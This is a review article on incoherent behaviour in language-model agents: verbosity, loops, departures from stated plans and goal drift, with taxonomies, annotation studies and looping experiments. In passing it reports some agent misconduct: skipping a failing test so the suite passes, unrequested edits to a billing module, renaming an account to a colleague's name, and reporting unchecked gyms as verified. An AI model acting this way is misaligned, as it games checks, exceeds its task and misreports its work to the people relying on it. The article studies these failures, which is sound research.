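# Incoherent behaviour in language-model agents: verbosity, loops, departures from plan and goal drift

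## What counts as incoherent behaviour in an agent

A language-model agent behaves incoherently when the parts of its behaviour do not fit together. It may repeat a step that has already failed, write pages where a line would do, announce one plan and carry out another, or end up working towards something nobody asked for. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it choose an action, receive the result and choose again, until it stops or something stops it. People use such agents to write software, do research and operate other programs, and one assignment can run to hundreds of actions. An agent that behaves incoherently may lack an ability the task requires, or it may have the ability but tend not to use it, and the two cases can look identical from the outside.

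### The agent cycle

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find and fix the one failing test in a billing program, without changing anything outside the test file. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result against an expected value. Someone changed the program's rounding rule last month, so it now correctly returns 20.00, but the test still checks for 19.99. The agent only needs to change that one number.

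*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that such a job starts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. The model receives this text as tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and produces new tokens one after another. Its output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run something outside the model. Here the model calls a tool to run all the tests. The harness runs them, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model, which then calls a tool to read the test file. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. Many harnesses also end a run after a fixed number of turns.

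A model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the context includes the model's own earlier commands, including any mistakes. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long. The output can also depend on chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, while at higher values two runs of the same job can diverge early on.

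A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

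### Four failures in one job

Verbosity is output or reasoning that is longer than the task needs and does not improve the result. For example, an agent opens a test file with an outdated number on line 14. It writes forty paragraphs, going back and forth over whether the rounding rule, the tax rate or the currency is wrong, and then changes 19.99 to 20.00. Length alone does not make an agent verbose, because it might have needed all forty paragraphs if the fault had been an obscure conflict between two tax rules. Cutting length can also do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and withdrew the instruction four days later. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction had hurt the quality of the code in combination with other changes to the prompt.

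In another run the agent tries to start the test from the wrong folder. The reply is that no such file exists. The agent issues the same command again and gets the same reply, five times over. A loop is repetition of text or actions without new information or progress, and papers differ on how much repetition it takes:

- *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counts any task in which the agent calls the same tool with identical arguments more than once.
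- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires three or more consecutive turns with the same call. It has a separate category, stagnant reasoning, for an agent that keeps restating one plan despite feedback.
- Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a system that monitors coding agents at Meta, also look for three calls in a row, but accept calls that are merely similar, as well as repeated edits to one file.
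- *AgentEHR* (2026), on agents that work with clinical records, has a category for near-identical calls to one tool over ten consecutive rounds, and another for more than fifteen similar calls scattered over the whole run.

So an agent that changed one small detail of the command on each of five attempts would count as looping under Nanda and colleagues' definition, but not under any of the others.

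Some repetition is sensible. If a command failed because a database was still starting up, a competent engineer would run the same command again after ten seconds. An agent that edits the test file and reruns the test after every edit also repeats one command many times, and learns something each time. A bare count of identical calls would flag both. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two successive stretches of a run, including their purposes and tool results, and calls the second a loop only if it repeats the first with no observable progress. This definition depends on a judgement of what counts as progress, which another language model makes in their system.

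Loops also occur in plain text, without tool calls. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts text as a loop only if it keeps repeating until it hits a fixed length limit, which excludes deliberate restatements and equations repeated before a normal ending. Loops can also occur without a preceding failure. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that computed the correct average profit within its first few turns, then kept rereading the same file and recomputing the same figure until it reached the turn limit.

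A third run begins with a plan to read the test, check its expected value against the rounding rule, and correct the value. The agent reads the test, but its next tool call marks the test as one to skip. The test no longer fails because it no longer runs, and nothing in the trace explains the change. This is a plan-execution mismatch, in which an agent's actions differ from the plan it stated or received, with no stated reason for the change. The nearest category in Bi and colleagues, action mismatch, is narrower because it compares an action only with the reasoning step immediately before it. An agent could pass that check at every step and still drop the third item of its plan.

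An agent should change its plan when the facts change. If the agent had found a note in the project's history showing that last month's rounding change was itself a mistake, it would have been right to stop and ask the developer. A stated reason separates this case from the skipped test, but only roughly, because an agent can state a poor reason. It can also have reasoning that an observer never sees. In Codex's history, for example, reasoning items contain a short summary, and the rest is encrypted. Codex does give the model a tool for recording and updating its plan, with an optional field for an explanation, so an observer can compare the agent's actions with what it recorded.

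In the last run, the agent corrects the number and then opens the billing module to confirm the rounding rule. It tidies an awkwardly written function there, then adjusts two others that depend on it. Forty steps later it is rewriting the module. Each step follows from the one before, but the developer asked only for the first. Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal during a run. Nanda and colleagues use a wider category, specification drift, which includes any deviation from what the user asked, from unrequested edits to over-long explanations. An agent whose very first edit was to the billing module would show specification drift but not goal drift, because it would never have pursued the assigned goal.

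The developer might also tell the agent, halfway through the run, to rewrite the module. The same forty edits would then follow the developer's instructions, and an agent that kept polishing the test file would be at fault. Any measure of goal drift therefore has to compare each action with the goal in force at that point.

### Low-level and high-level incoherence

Verbosity and loops are low-level incoherence, which an observer can detect from the outputs alone, mainly by comparing them with one another. Five identical commands look wrong even to someone who does not know the task. Plan-execution mismatch and goal drift are high-level incoherence, which an observer can detect only by comparing actions with a plan or a goal. An agent's edits to a billing module might all be excellent code, and a reader who had not seen the original request would not notice that they departed from it.

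This division is a convenience, and verbosity does not fit it neatly, because nobody can judge whether a text is longer than the task needs without knowing something about the task. Researchers also divide failures in other ways. Bi and colleagues sort them by whether they appear in reasoning, control flow (the order of steps and when to stop) or action. Nanda and colleagues class loops as reasoning problems, but the five commands from the wrong folder would also fit their category of tool call failures, which covers agents that ignore a failed call and do not adjust. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) merged more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six groups, and they grant that another team might have drawn the boundaries somewhat differently. Counts of "loops" or "drift" from two papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

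### Inability, tendency or neither

An agent that runs the same command five times may lack a capability, or the fault may lie in its disposition. Capability means what a model can do under favourable conditions. Disposition, which many papers call propensity, means what it tends to do in given conditions, among the things it can do. Suppose the command keeps returning the error "no such file". If the model cannot connect that message with the folder it is working in, however anyone phrases the question, it lacks the capability. If it recognises at once that it is in the wrong folder when shown the error in a fresh conversation, the fault lies in its disposition. Because the model predicts text from the text before it, the four copies of the command already in the context may have made a fifth the most likely continuation. Training that rewarded persistence could have the same effect.

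The trace is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside it, such as how the model behaves when the prompt changes. Researchers have built formal measures of disposition for this purpose. Running the same job repeatedly also helps, because it shows how much of the model's error comes from variation between runs (its error-incoherence) and how much from one consistent mistake.

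Some classifications assign a cause anyway. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, wrote guidelines for evaluators that list repetitive behaviour among failures of disposition, which a little training or a better harness should fix. The guidelines class forgetting the goal as a "real" failure, one without an obvious fix. They put persisting too long with an unpromising strategy in another category, for habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, although in a trace it could look much like repetition. METR described all this as informed guesswork that it had not tested. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, attribute repetitive looping to inertia, meaning that the agent becomes locked into its early habits, and incoherent planning to a gap in capability. They offer a separate measurement in support of locking in general, but they infer the cause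 in each run from the label, without checking whether that particular agent could have done otherwise.

The answer affects how a developer should fix the agent. If the model cannot interpret the error message, the developer needs to train it further or replace it with a stronger one. If it can but does not, the developer might change what training rewards, or change the harness. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), for example, the harness inserts a note after an exact repeat, advising the model to read the latest result carefully before trying again. This reminder could be enough for a model that understands the result, but one that does not would more likely try a different wrong command.

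The cause of incoherent behaviour also matters for judging risk. METR wanted test scores to reflect what a model could do after plausible improvements, because whoever deploys or steals a model may also improve it. If an agent fails a dangerous task only because of a habit that a little training would remove, the failure offers little reassurance. Goal drift raises a different concern. An agent that rewrote the billing module because it forgot the instruction needs a better memory, but if it could still state the instruction correctly, it might override other instructions too.

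Incoherent behaviour sometimes comes from a fault in the harness rather than the model. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear a session's older reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and Anthropic reports that it seemed "forgetful and repetitive" until a fix on 10 April. The company found no fault in the layer that runs the model. Ordinary design choices might produce similar symptoms. The harness that Luo and colleagues used discarded the earliest messages, except the standing instructions, once the history passed 200 messages, so an agent in a long run could have seemed to forget a finding that the harness had removed.

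Instructions can also mislead an agent. If the developer had written only "fix the failing test without touching other files", an agent could reasonably have thought the program had to pass the test, and edited only the billing module. METR counts such cases as bugs in the task, and Anthropic gives a real example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic check looked for it in one particular place. An investigator therefore has to read the exact text the model received at each step, which may differ from what the developer thought the harness was sending, before drawing conclusions about the model from a loop or drift.

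## What annotated records and long deployments show

The simplest way to learn how often agents loop, leave their plans or lose their goals is to read traces and count the failures. But two readers often describe the same run differently. For example, one may write that the agent went in circles and the other that it ignored an error message. Researchers therefore agree on a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of named failures with definitions, before they start counting.

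### How researchers make a failure taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which several later schemes build on. A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents that exchange messages, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it. To build the taxonomy, the team read about 150 traces closely, wrote down whatever had gone wrong and grouped their notes into categories. Several people then labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and rewrote the definitions they had disagreed about. MAST has 14 failures in three groups: faults in how the system was specified and designed, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result.

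They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance. If p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e the share they would agree on by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare failures. Suppose two readers each find a certain failure in 10 of 100 traces. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82 traces, because both would usually say no. If they agree on 98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.89. Human annotators for MAST reached 0.88. A language model doing the same work reached 0.77, and Cemri and colleagues used it to label more than 1,600 traces, more than they could have read themselves.

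Step repetition, in which an agent needlessly repeats a completed step, made up about 16% of the labels. Reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning, made up about 13%. Task derailment, in which agents move away from the objective, made up about 7%. The percentages for all 14 failures add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of labels. Because one run can carry several labels, they do not give the proportion of runs that contained a loop. The data also cover only multi-agent systems, where some failures have causes that a single agent could not have. For example, two agents might both carry out a step because neither told the other it was done.

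Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to a smaller set in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and counted the runs that contained each one. Of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, 33 contained step repetition (35%), 43 contained a reasoning-action mismatch (45%) and 15 contained task derailment (16%). Each run had 2.9 labels on average, so these are roughly 12%, 16% and 5% of all labels. Those shares are close to the MAST figures, although nearly all the runs came from a different dataset. Because all 95 runs failed, the counts don't show how often agents loop in runs that succeed.

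A model's reliability as an annotator depends on what it has to decide. Bi and colleagues took successful runs and inserted one failure into each, so they knew the right answer in advance. When they asked models directly to name the failure responsible, the best, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time. This task is harder than the labelling in MAST because the model has to find the one fault that made the run fail among everything that looks wrong, rather than say which failures are present in the trace.

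Luo and colleagues built UltraHorizon, a set of long tasks in which an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. They read traces and named eight recurring failures, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the runs using a written prompt. The prompt's instruction to answer "no" when uncertain should, if anything, make the counts too low. The prompt also listed a presumed cause for each failure, such as early habits for repetitive looping, so the labels are not independent evidence that habit caused the looping.

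### Where four schemes put the same failures

The table lists the nearest category in each scheme for each of the four kinds of incoherence. The last column refers to Albayaydh and colleagues' six groups.

| Failure | Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | Luo and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | Albayaydh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | No category | No category | No category | No category |
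| Loop | Step repetition, under specification and system design | Repetitive looping; also error propagation, if the same error recurs | Step loop, under control flow | Repeated calls under tool use; unproductive loops under long-horizon degradation |
| Plan-execution mismatch | Reasoning-action mismatch, under misalignment between agents | Incoherent planning, in part | Action mismatch, under action | No exact category; nearest is planning failures |
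| Goal drift | Task derailment, under misalignment between agents | No category; forgotten constraints count as memory issues | Instruction unfollowing, under reasoning, in part | Loss of task focus under planning; lost objectives under long-horizon degradation |

None of the schemes has a category for verbosity, probably because annotators tend to start from failed runs. An agent that writes forty paragraphs and then makes the right edit has completed its task, so its run may never enter the sample. Annotated traces are therefore a poor source of evidence on excess length.

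Loops appear in every column, but under headings that suggest different repairs. Given the same repeated command, a developer who follows MAST would first look at how the system was designed, for instance whether anyone had told the agents when to stop, while one who follows Luo and colleagues would look at the model's tendencies.

Albayaydh and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that schemes overlap when their makers annotated traces separately, and they note that the three groups in MAST map closely onto groups of their own. But they built their groups from the categories of earlier papers, including MAST, and Bi and colleagues also drew on MAST for their list, so some of the agreement comes from reusing the same categories. The overlap is better evidence that researchers find these categories usable than that agents fail in these particular ways.

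Even within one scheme, the labels depend a good deal on who or what reads the run. Luo and colleagues reproduce a run in which an agent using the model DeepSeek-V3 has to work out how an alien species inherits its traits. The agent crosses a blue organism with a white one, writes a note, looks up the offspring, then crosses another blue with another white. It repeats this for dozens of steps, writing nearly the same note each time. Gemini labelled the run as repetitive looping, but every cross used different organisms, so a detector that looks for identical tool calls would have found none among the crosses.

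The same stretch could also count as a plan-execution mismatch. In its notes, the agent repeatedly lists why so many of the offspring die as the next thing to investigate, but then makes another blue-and-white cross. The deaths mattered because one of the hidden rules, worth 20 of the 100 points, was that a certain combination of three gene variants kills the organism. The loop and the dropped plan may have been a single failure, which an annotator could have recorded under either name or both.

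### Errors that begin early and surface late

Labels of this kind also don't record when a failure began. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which agents do office work. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied.

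The agent was waiting because it believed that Alex had received the question, and waiting for a colleague to answer is reasonable. Read alone, the end of this trace looks like a long loop, but the useful place to intervene was 81 turns earlier.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues recorded, for each of the 95 runs, the earliest fault that led to the final failure and the step at which the failure became visible. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public dataset of failed multi-agent runs on research questions. In those runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to visible failure was 67% of the run's length. The most common fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), in which an agent asserted something it had never looked up or checked. Misread or dropped results accounted for another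 11%.

Some of this earliness comes from the method, since looking for the earliest relevant fault tends to turn up an early one. The annotator was a language model, Claude, working from a written protocol, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators. An indirect check is possible because people had already marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of runs. It was earlier in 37 of 88 runs and later in 11. Where it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step people had marked merely acted on it. Wang and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,794 traces of coding agents, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

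Agents often had the evidence they needed to notice the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, before the failure surfaced, the trace contained a result or message that contradicted the mistaken belief. The agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in some agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to check a list of gyms, remarked that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

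The 19 runs give the most direct evidence on whether agents lack an ability. In these runs the agent wrote down the contradicting fact, so failure to notice it cannot explain what the agent did next. The agent may still have failed to understand what the fact implied, which would also be a lack of ability. The 41 runs in which the agent did not mention the evidence are harder to interpret, because the agent may have overlooked the evidence or seen it and ignored it.

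Noticing a loop did not help much either. Magentic-One, one of the systems in the sample, has a coordinating agent that records progress and checks it for loops. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 41% of its runs. Across all systems, agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Wang and colleagues found that none of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty plan, and four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in another form. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a website lists an opening date might stop scrolling when told it is repeating itself, then search the same site through its menu. A harness that only interrupts repeated commands could also leave the mistaken belief in place.

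These figures probably understate how well agents correct themselves. The sample included only failed runs, and a run in which the agent noticed the contradiction and recovered would have been more likely to succeed. Claude also knew that each run had failed when reading it, which makes an isolated piece of contrary evidence easier to spot than it would have been during the run. Both datasets date from 2025, so the runs come from models at least a year older than the study.

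### Whether one error leads to more

People often explain the failures of long runs by multiplying probabilities. If a task has N necessary steps and an agent gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is p^N. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps. On this account, longer runs fail more often because they have more steps, even if the agent's accuracy per step stays the same.

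The real figure can differ from p^N for two reasons. Long runs can be safer than the formula implies because agents can recover from errors, or riskier because one error can make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model with invented numbers to show how much recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If a contaminated run can never become clean again, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

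The 95 annotated runs cannot supply the true recovery rate, since they exclude the runs that recovered and succeeded. To judge whether errors breed errors, Wang and colleagues turn to other researchers' results. They treat the idea as a working hypothesis, and their own annotations do not test it. The evidence they gather varies in strength:

- Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier outputs. The models' later accuracy fell. Since the researchers chose where to put the errors, the difficulty of the task cannot explain the drop.
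- Lee (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models. After a tool call that departed from the usual route to a solution, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it as well.
- In the original tests of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After a failed edit the figure was 57.2%.

The SWE-agent figures are the easiest to misread because hard edits fail more often than easy ones, so an edit that has already failed once is more likely to be a hard one. The success rate would be lower after a failure even if failing had no effect on the agent. The same problem affects attempts to predict failure from the opening of a run. In the pooled data that Wang and colleagues cite, such predictions succeed mostly by telling hard tasks from easy ones. Among runs of the same task, they do little better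 than chance.

Sinha and colleagues' result is the most informative of the three about cause. Their models had the plan and the knowledge but performed worse when the record of their own work contained mistakes, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the decline. The models may have continued the pattern of mistakes, or they may have been unable to ignore it. The result, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is consistent with both explanations.

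### Long simulations and the limits of memory

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Backlund and Petersson (2025), an agent runs a vending business. Each decision is simple, such as what to order and when, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, every model tested had some runs that derailed after the model misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repeated loops. These breakdowns did not coincide with the point at which the agent's context filled up, which suggests that a full context was not the cause.

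If lack of space had caused the breakdowns, they should have clustered around or after that point. The result therefore counts against the simplest memory explanation, though memory could still play a part, because an agent can fail to use information that is still in its context. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of web agents that supports the same conclusion. Agents that completed 40–50% of tasks in a short version completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a longer history, even though the relevant information could still be within the model's context. The traces suggested that the agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, and seldom because they simply failed to look something up.

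UltraHorizon found that allowing an agent more steps did not reliably improve its results. Luo and colleagues tested the model GLM-4.5 with limits of 25 to 150 steps in each environment, with 32 runs at each setting. On a grid where five letters had hidden effects, the average score peaked at 7.30 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the genetics task, the agent did best with the lowest step limit. Results improved when the harness cleared the history as it approached the model's context limit and told the agent to reread its own notes.

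That improvement suggests that an overly long history was part of the problem, but clearing the history also frees space, removes clutter and deletes the record of repeated actions that the model might otherwise have continued. The longest runs on the grid, which averaged about 250 tool calls, had also passed the harness's 200-message limit. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the agent lacked space for what it needed to remember or was repeating its own earlier actions.

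Luo and colleagues also varied the number of hidden rules on the grid, with no limit on exploration. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the available points with one rule to 5.62% with five. They conclude that sustaining reasoning over a long task is the main obstacle, more than the difficulty of any single rule. But the available points grow with the number of rules. The scores convert to about 0.34 rules found per run with one rule, and about 0.28 with any number from two to five.

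An agent that handled each of five rules as well as it handled one would have found about 1.7 per run. The agent found fewer, but the number it found barely changed from two rules upwards. That could mean that it lost track of the task after its first discovery. The results would look the same if it tended to stop exploring once it had one answer it accepted, and Luo and colleagues observe that some models submit their results too early when they are free to choose.

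Forcing an agent to continue may also produce loops. In the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 71 tool calls when it had to complete 25 experiments and about 12 when it could stop at any time, and it scored slightly higher when it could stop. An agent that has nothing new to try after a dozen calls but must keep experimenting can do little except repeat itself, so some of the repetition in such tests may result from their rules. People given the same tools did better, but still not well. The 33 human participants averaged 26.52 points, against 14.33 for the best model.

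Luo and colleagues base their case for locking on token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means that the model is nearly certain what comes next. GLM-4.5's median entropy declined over the course of a run in all three environments, then rose a little at the end, when the agent wrote its final answer. The decline is compatible with locking, since a model locked into a routine should become more predictable. But so should a model that has settled on the right approach, or one that repeatedly fills in the same note template. It would take a comparison between looping and productive runs to show that the decline is specific to locking.

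Both simulations tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are not estimates for the agents of late 2026. Developers' incident reports from 2026 describe agents that persistently pursued aims nobody had authorised, which is almost the opposite of disorder.

### The same label, different causes

Wang and colleagues compared the MAST labels on their 95 runs with the faults that first caused problems, and found that no common label corresponded to a single kind of fault. In 9 of the 15 runs labelled as task derailment, for example, the fault arose when the task was passed to the agents, before work had properly begun. Typically, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the question. The label covered both agents that worked faithfully on the wrong question and agents that strayed from the right one. Only the agents that strayed could have shown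 goal drift, because the others never received the original goal.

Some recorded failures were not the fault of any agent. A text search of the whole Who&When dataset showed that 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and that answer counted as the failure. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browses the web. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run.

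Loops also had mixed origins. Of the 33 runs with step repetition, 17 began with a wrong decision, 7 with a fabrication and 6 with a result that an agent misread or dropped. The 17 wrong decisions were not necessarily cases of disposition. Wang and colleagues reserve that category for choices made with adequate information, but the model may have been unable to use the information it had.

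## Experiments on repeated text and excess length

Annotated traces can show that an agent got stuck in a loop, but seldom why. To find causes, researchers give models short problems with known answers, change one condition at a time and look at the probabilities the model assigns to each next token. In most of these experiments the model has no tools, and researchers study the text it writes while working towards an answer. In an agent, this text is the reasoning between tool calls.

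Language models have long tended to repeat themselves. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that methods which search for the most likely continuation produce repetitive, generic text. Picking at random from all possible tokens avoided the loops but produced near-nonsense, so the paper proposed nucleus sampling, which picks at random from only the most probable tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) traced repetition to the standard training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever token comes next in the training text. Models trained this way gave repeated sequences more probability than human writing warrants. Loops became milder as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long working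 before they answer.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured looping in nine open reasoning models. The models attempted the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to about 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

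This rule is strict on purpose. When the team tried a looser one, ten tokens occurring ten times, the rate for the model QwQ-32B at temperature zero rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra answers the looser rule flagged across the models they tested and found nearly all of them harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. However, the strict rule misses a model that repeats the same point in different words.

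All nine models looped at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, and looped less as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. Among DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) looped in 76% of answers, the 7-billion model in 49% and the 32-billion model in 37%. A distilled model, or student, is trained on text written by another model, its teacher. The students OpenThinker3-1.5B and OpenThinker3-7B looped in 30% and 10% of answers, while their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

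Pipis and colleagues argue that a student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap must come from errors in what the student learned. The argument is sound, but the teacher is also much larger than its students, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of copying. Size is not the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B loops in 4% of answers and the largest distilled Qwen model loops in 37%, although both have 32 billion parameters.

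Most models looped more often on harder problems. The team ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared loops on the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its answers to the easy problems and 51% of its answers to the hard ones.

The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and a variant of it, which looped more on easy problems. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it often solved the problem and presented the answer but then failed to stop, repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end. It got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems.

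### When going back is the easier step

Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning turns into repetition by starting with a model that has to choose between a step forward, such as writing the next line of a proof, and a step back, such as restating something already established. Restating is easy to learn because the words are already in the context, but the next line is hard because the right one depends on details of the problem that the model may not pick up.

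Suppose that in the training text the right step follows 70% of the time and a step back follows 30% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would always take the right step at temperature zero, because that step is more likely. Now suppose the model cannot distinguish the right step from four others, each of which is right in some other problem that looks the same to the model. It still learns that some step forward follows 70% of the time, but it splits that 70% equally among the five candidates, giving each 14%. The step back keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely single option. At temperature zero the model therefore always steps back, although it has correctly learned that going back is usually wrong.

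Their Proposition 3.1 states the general case. There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step, and an easy step that follows with probability p in all of them. A model that cannot tell the situations apart must use one set of probabilities throughout: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Training minimises the average loss

ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) (log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

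where the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm makes it very costly to give almost no probability to a step that turns out to be right, so the model cannot gamble on one candidate. The minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each of the others. The easy step wins at temperature zero whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, two indistinguishable candidates would get 0.35 each and the model would still go forward, but with three they get 0.23 each and it turns back.

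A single wrong choice becomes a loop because stepping back returns the model to nearly the same situation, where the same calculation gives the same result. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but the model is only splitting its probability among options it cannot distinguish, not weighing risks.

They tested the idea on an artificial task. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received a map with a start point, a junction and five paths leading from the junction, one of which ended at the goal. It learned from example walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. After training, the model at temperature zero often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of trials, well below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the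 paths were shorter, the right one was easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

The network was large enough to represent the correct solution to the longer maps, but training did not find it. The trained model therefore could not pick the right path, and this showed up as looping. But looping also made the model look less capable than it was, since even blind guessing would have done better.

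The maps are far simpler than mathematics, so the researchers also looked for the same pattern in a real model. In one AIME problem, twelve letters are put into six alphabetical pairs, and the solver must find the probability that the last pair in the sorted list contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue from there five times at temperature zero. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

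They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at higher temperatures and had GPT-5 check whether each contained a useful insight into the problem. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. The student could therefore produce a useful insight, but seldom did. Its difficulty came partly from the rule of always choosing the most likely token and partly from being weaker than the teacher.

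### Making the same mistake again

Other loops come from repeating the same mistake. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, noticed it and started again, then made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle several times. Unlike a model that keeps restating a fact, it moved forward in its reasoning on each attempt, but followed the same wrong steps.

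Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with the same kind of map but different training walks. Each walk followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end. If that path was wrong, the walk returned to the start and repeated the process. All five paths were equally good, so no choice at the junction was hard, and the model should have learned a probability of 0.2 for each. It came close, with errors of perhaps 0.05 either way. But the errors persisted between visits, which made them more harmful than errors of the same size that varied. The model ranked the same path first on consecutive visits 80% of the time.

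The bias must have come from the trained network itself, not from the model copying its earlier choice, which it could see in its context. The path it ranked second also stayed the same 60% of the time, and at temperature zero the model never takes its second choice, so the context contained no earlier second choice to copy.

At temperature zero, the model took its most-visited path almost 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in 44% of trials. With some randomness, it reached the goal in about 99%. The network and the task were the same, so the model was already able to reach the goal, and the rule for picking the next token prevented it from doing so. The model also stopped revisiting any path at temperature zero when the researchers altered the example walks used in training to slightly favour untried paths.

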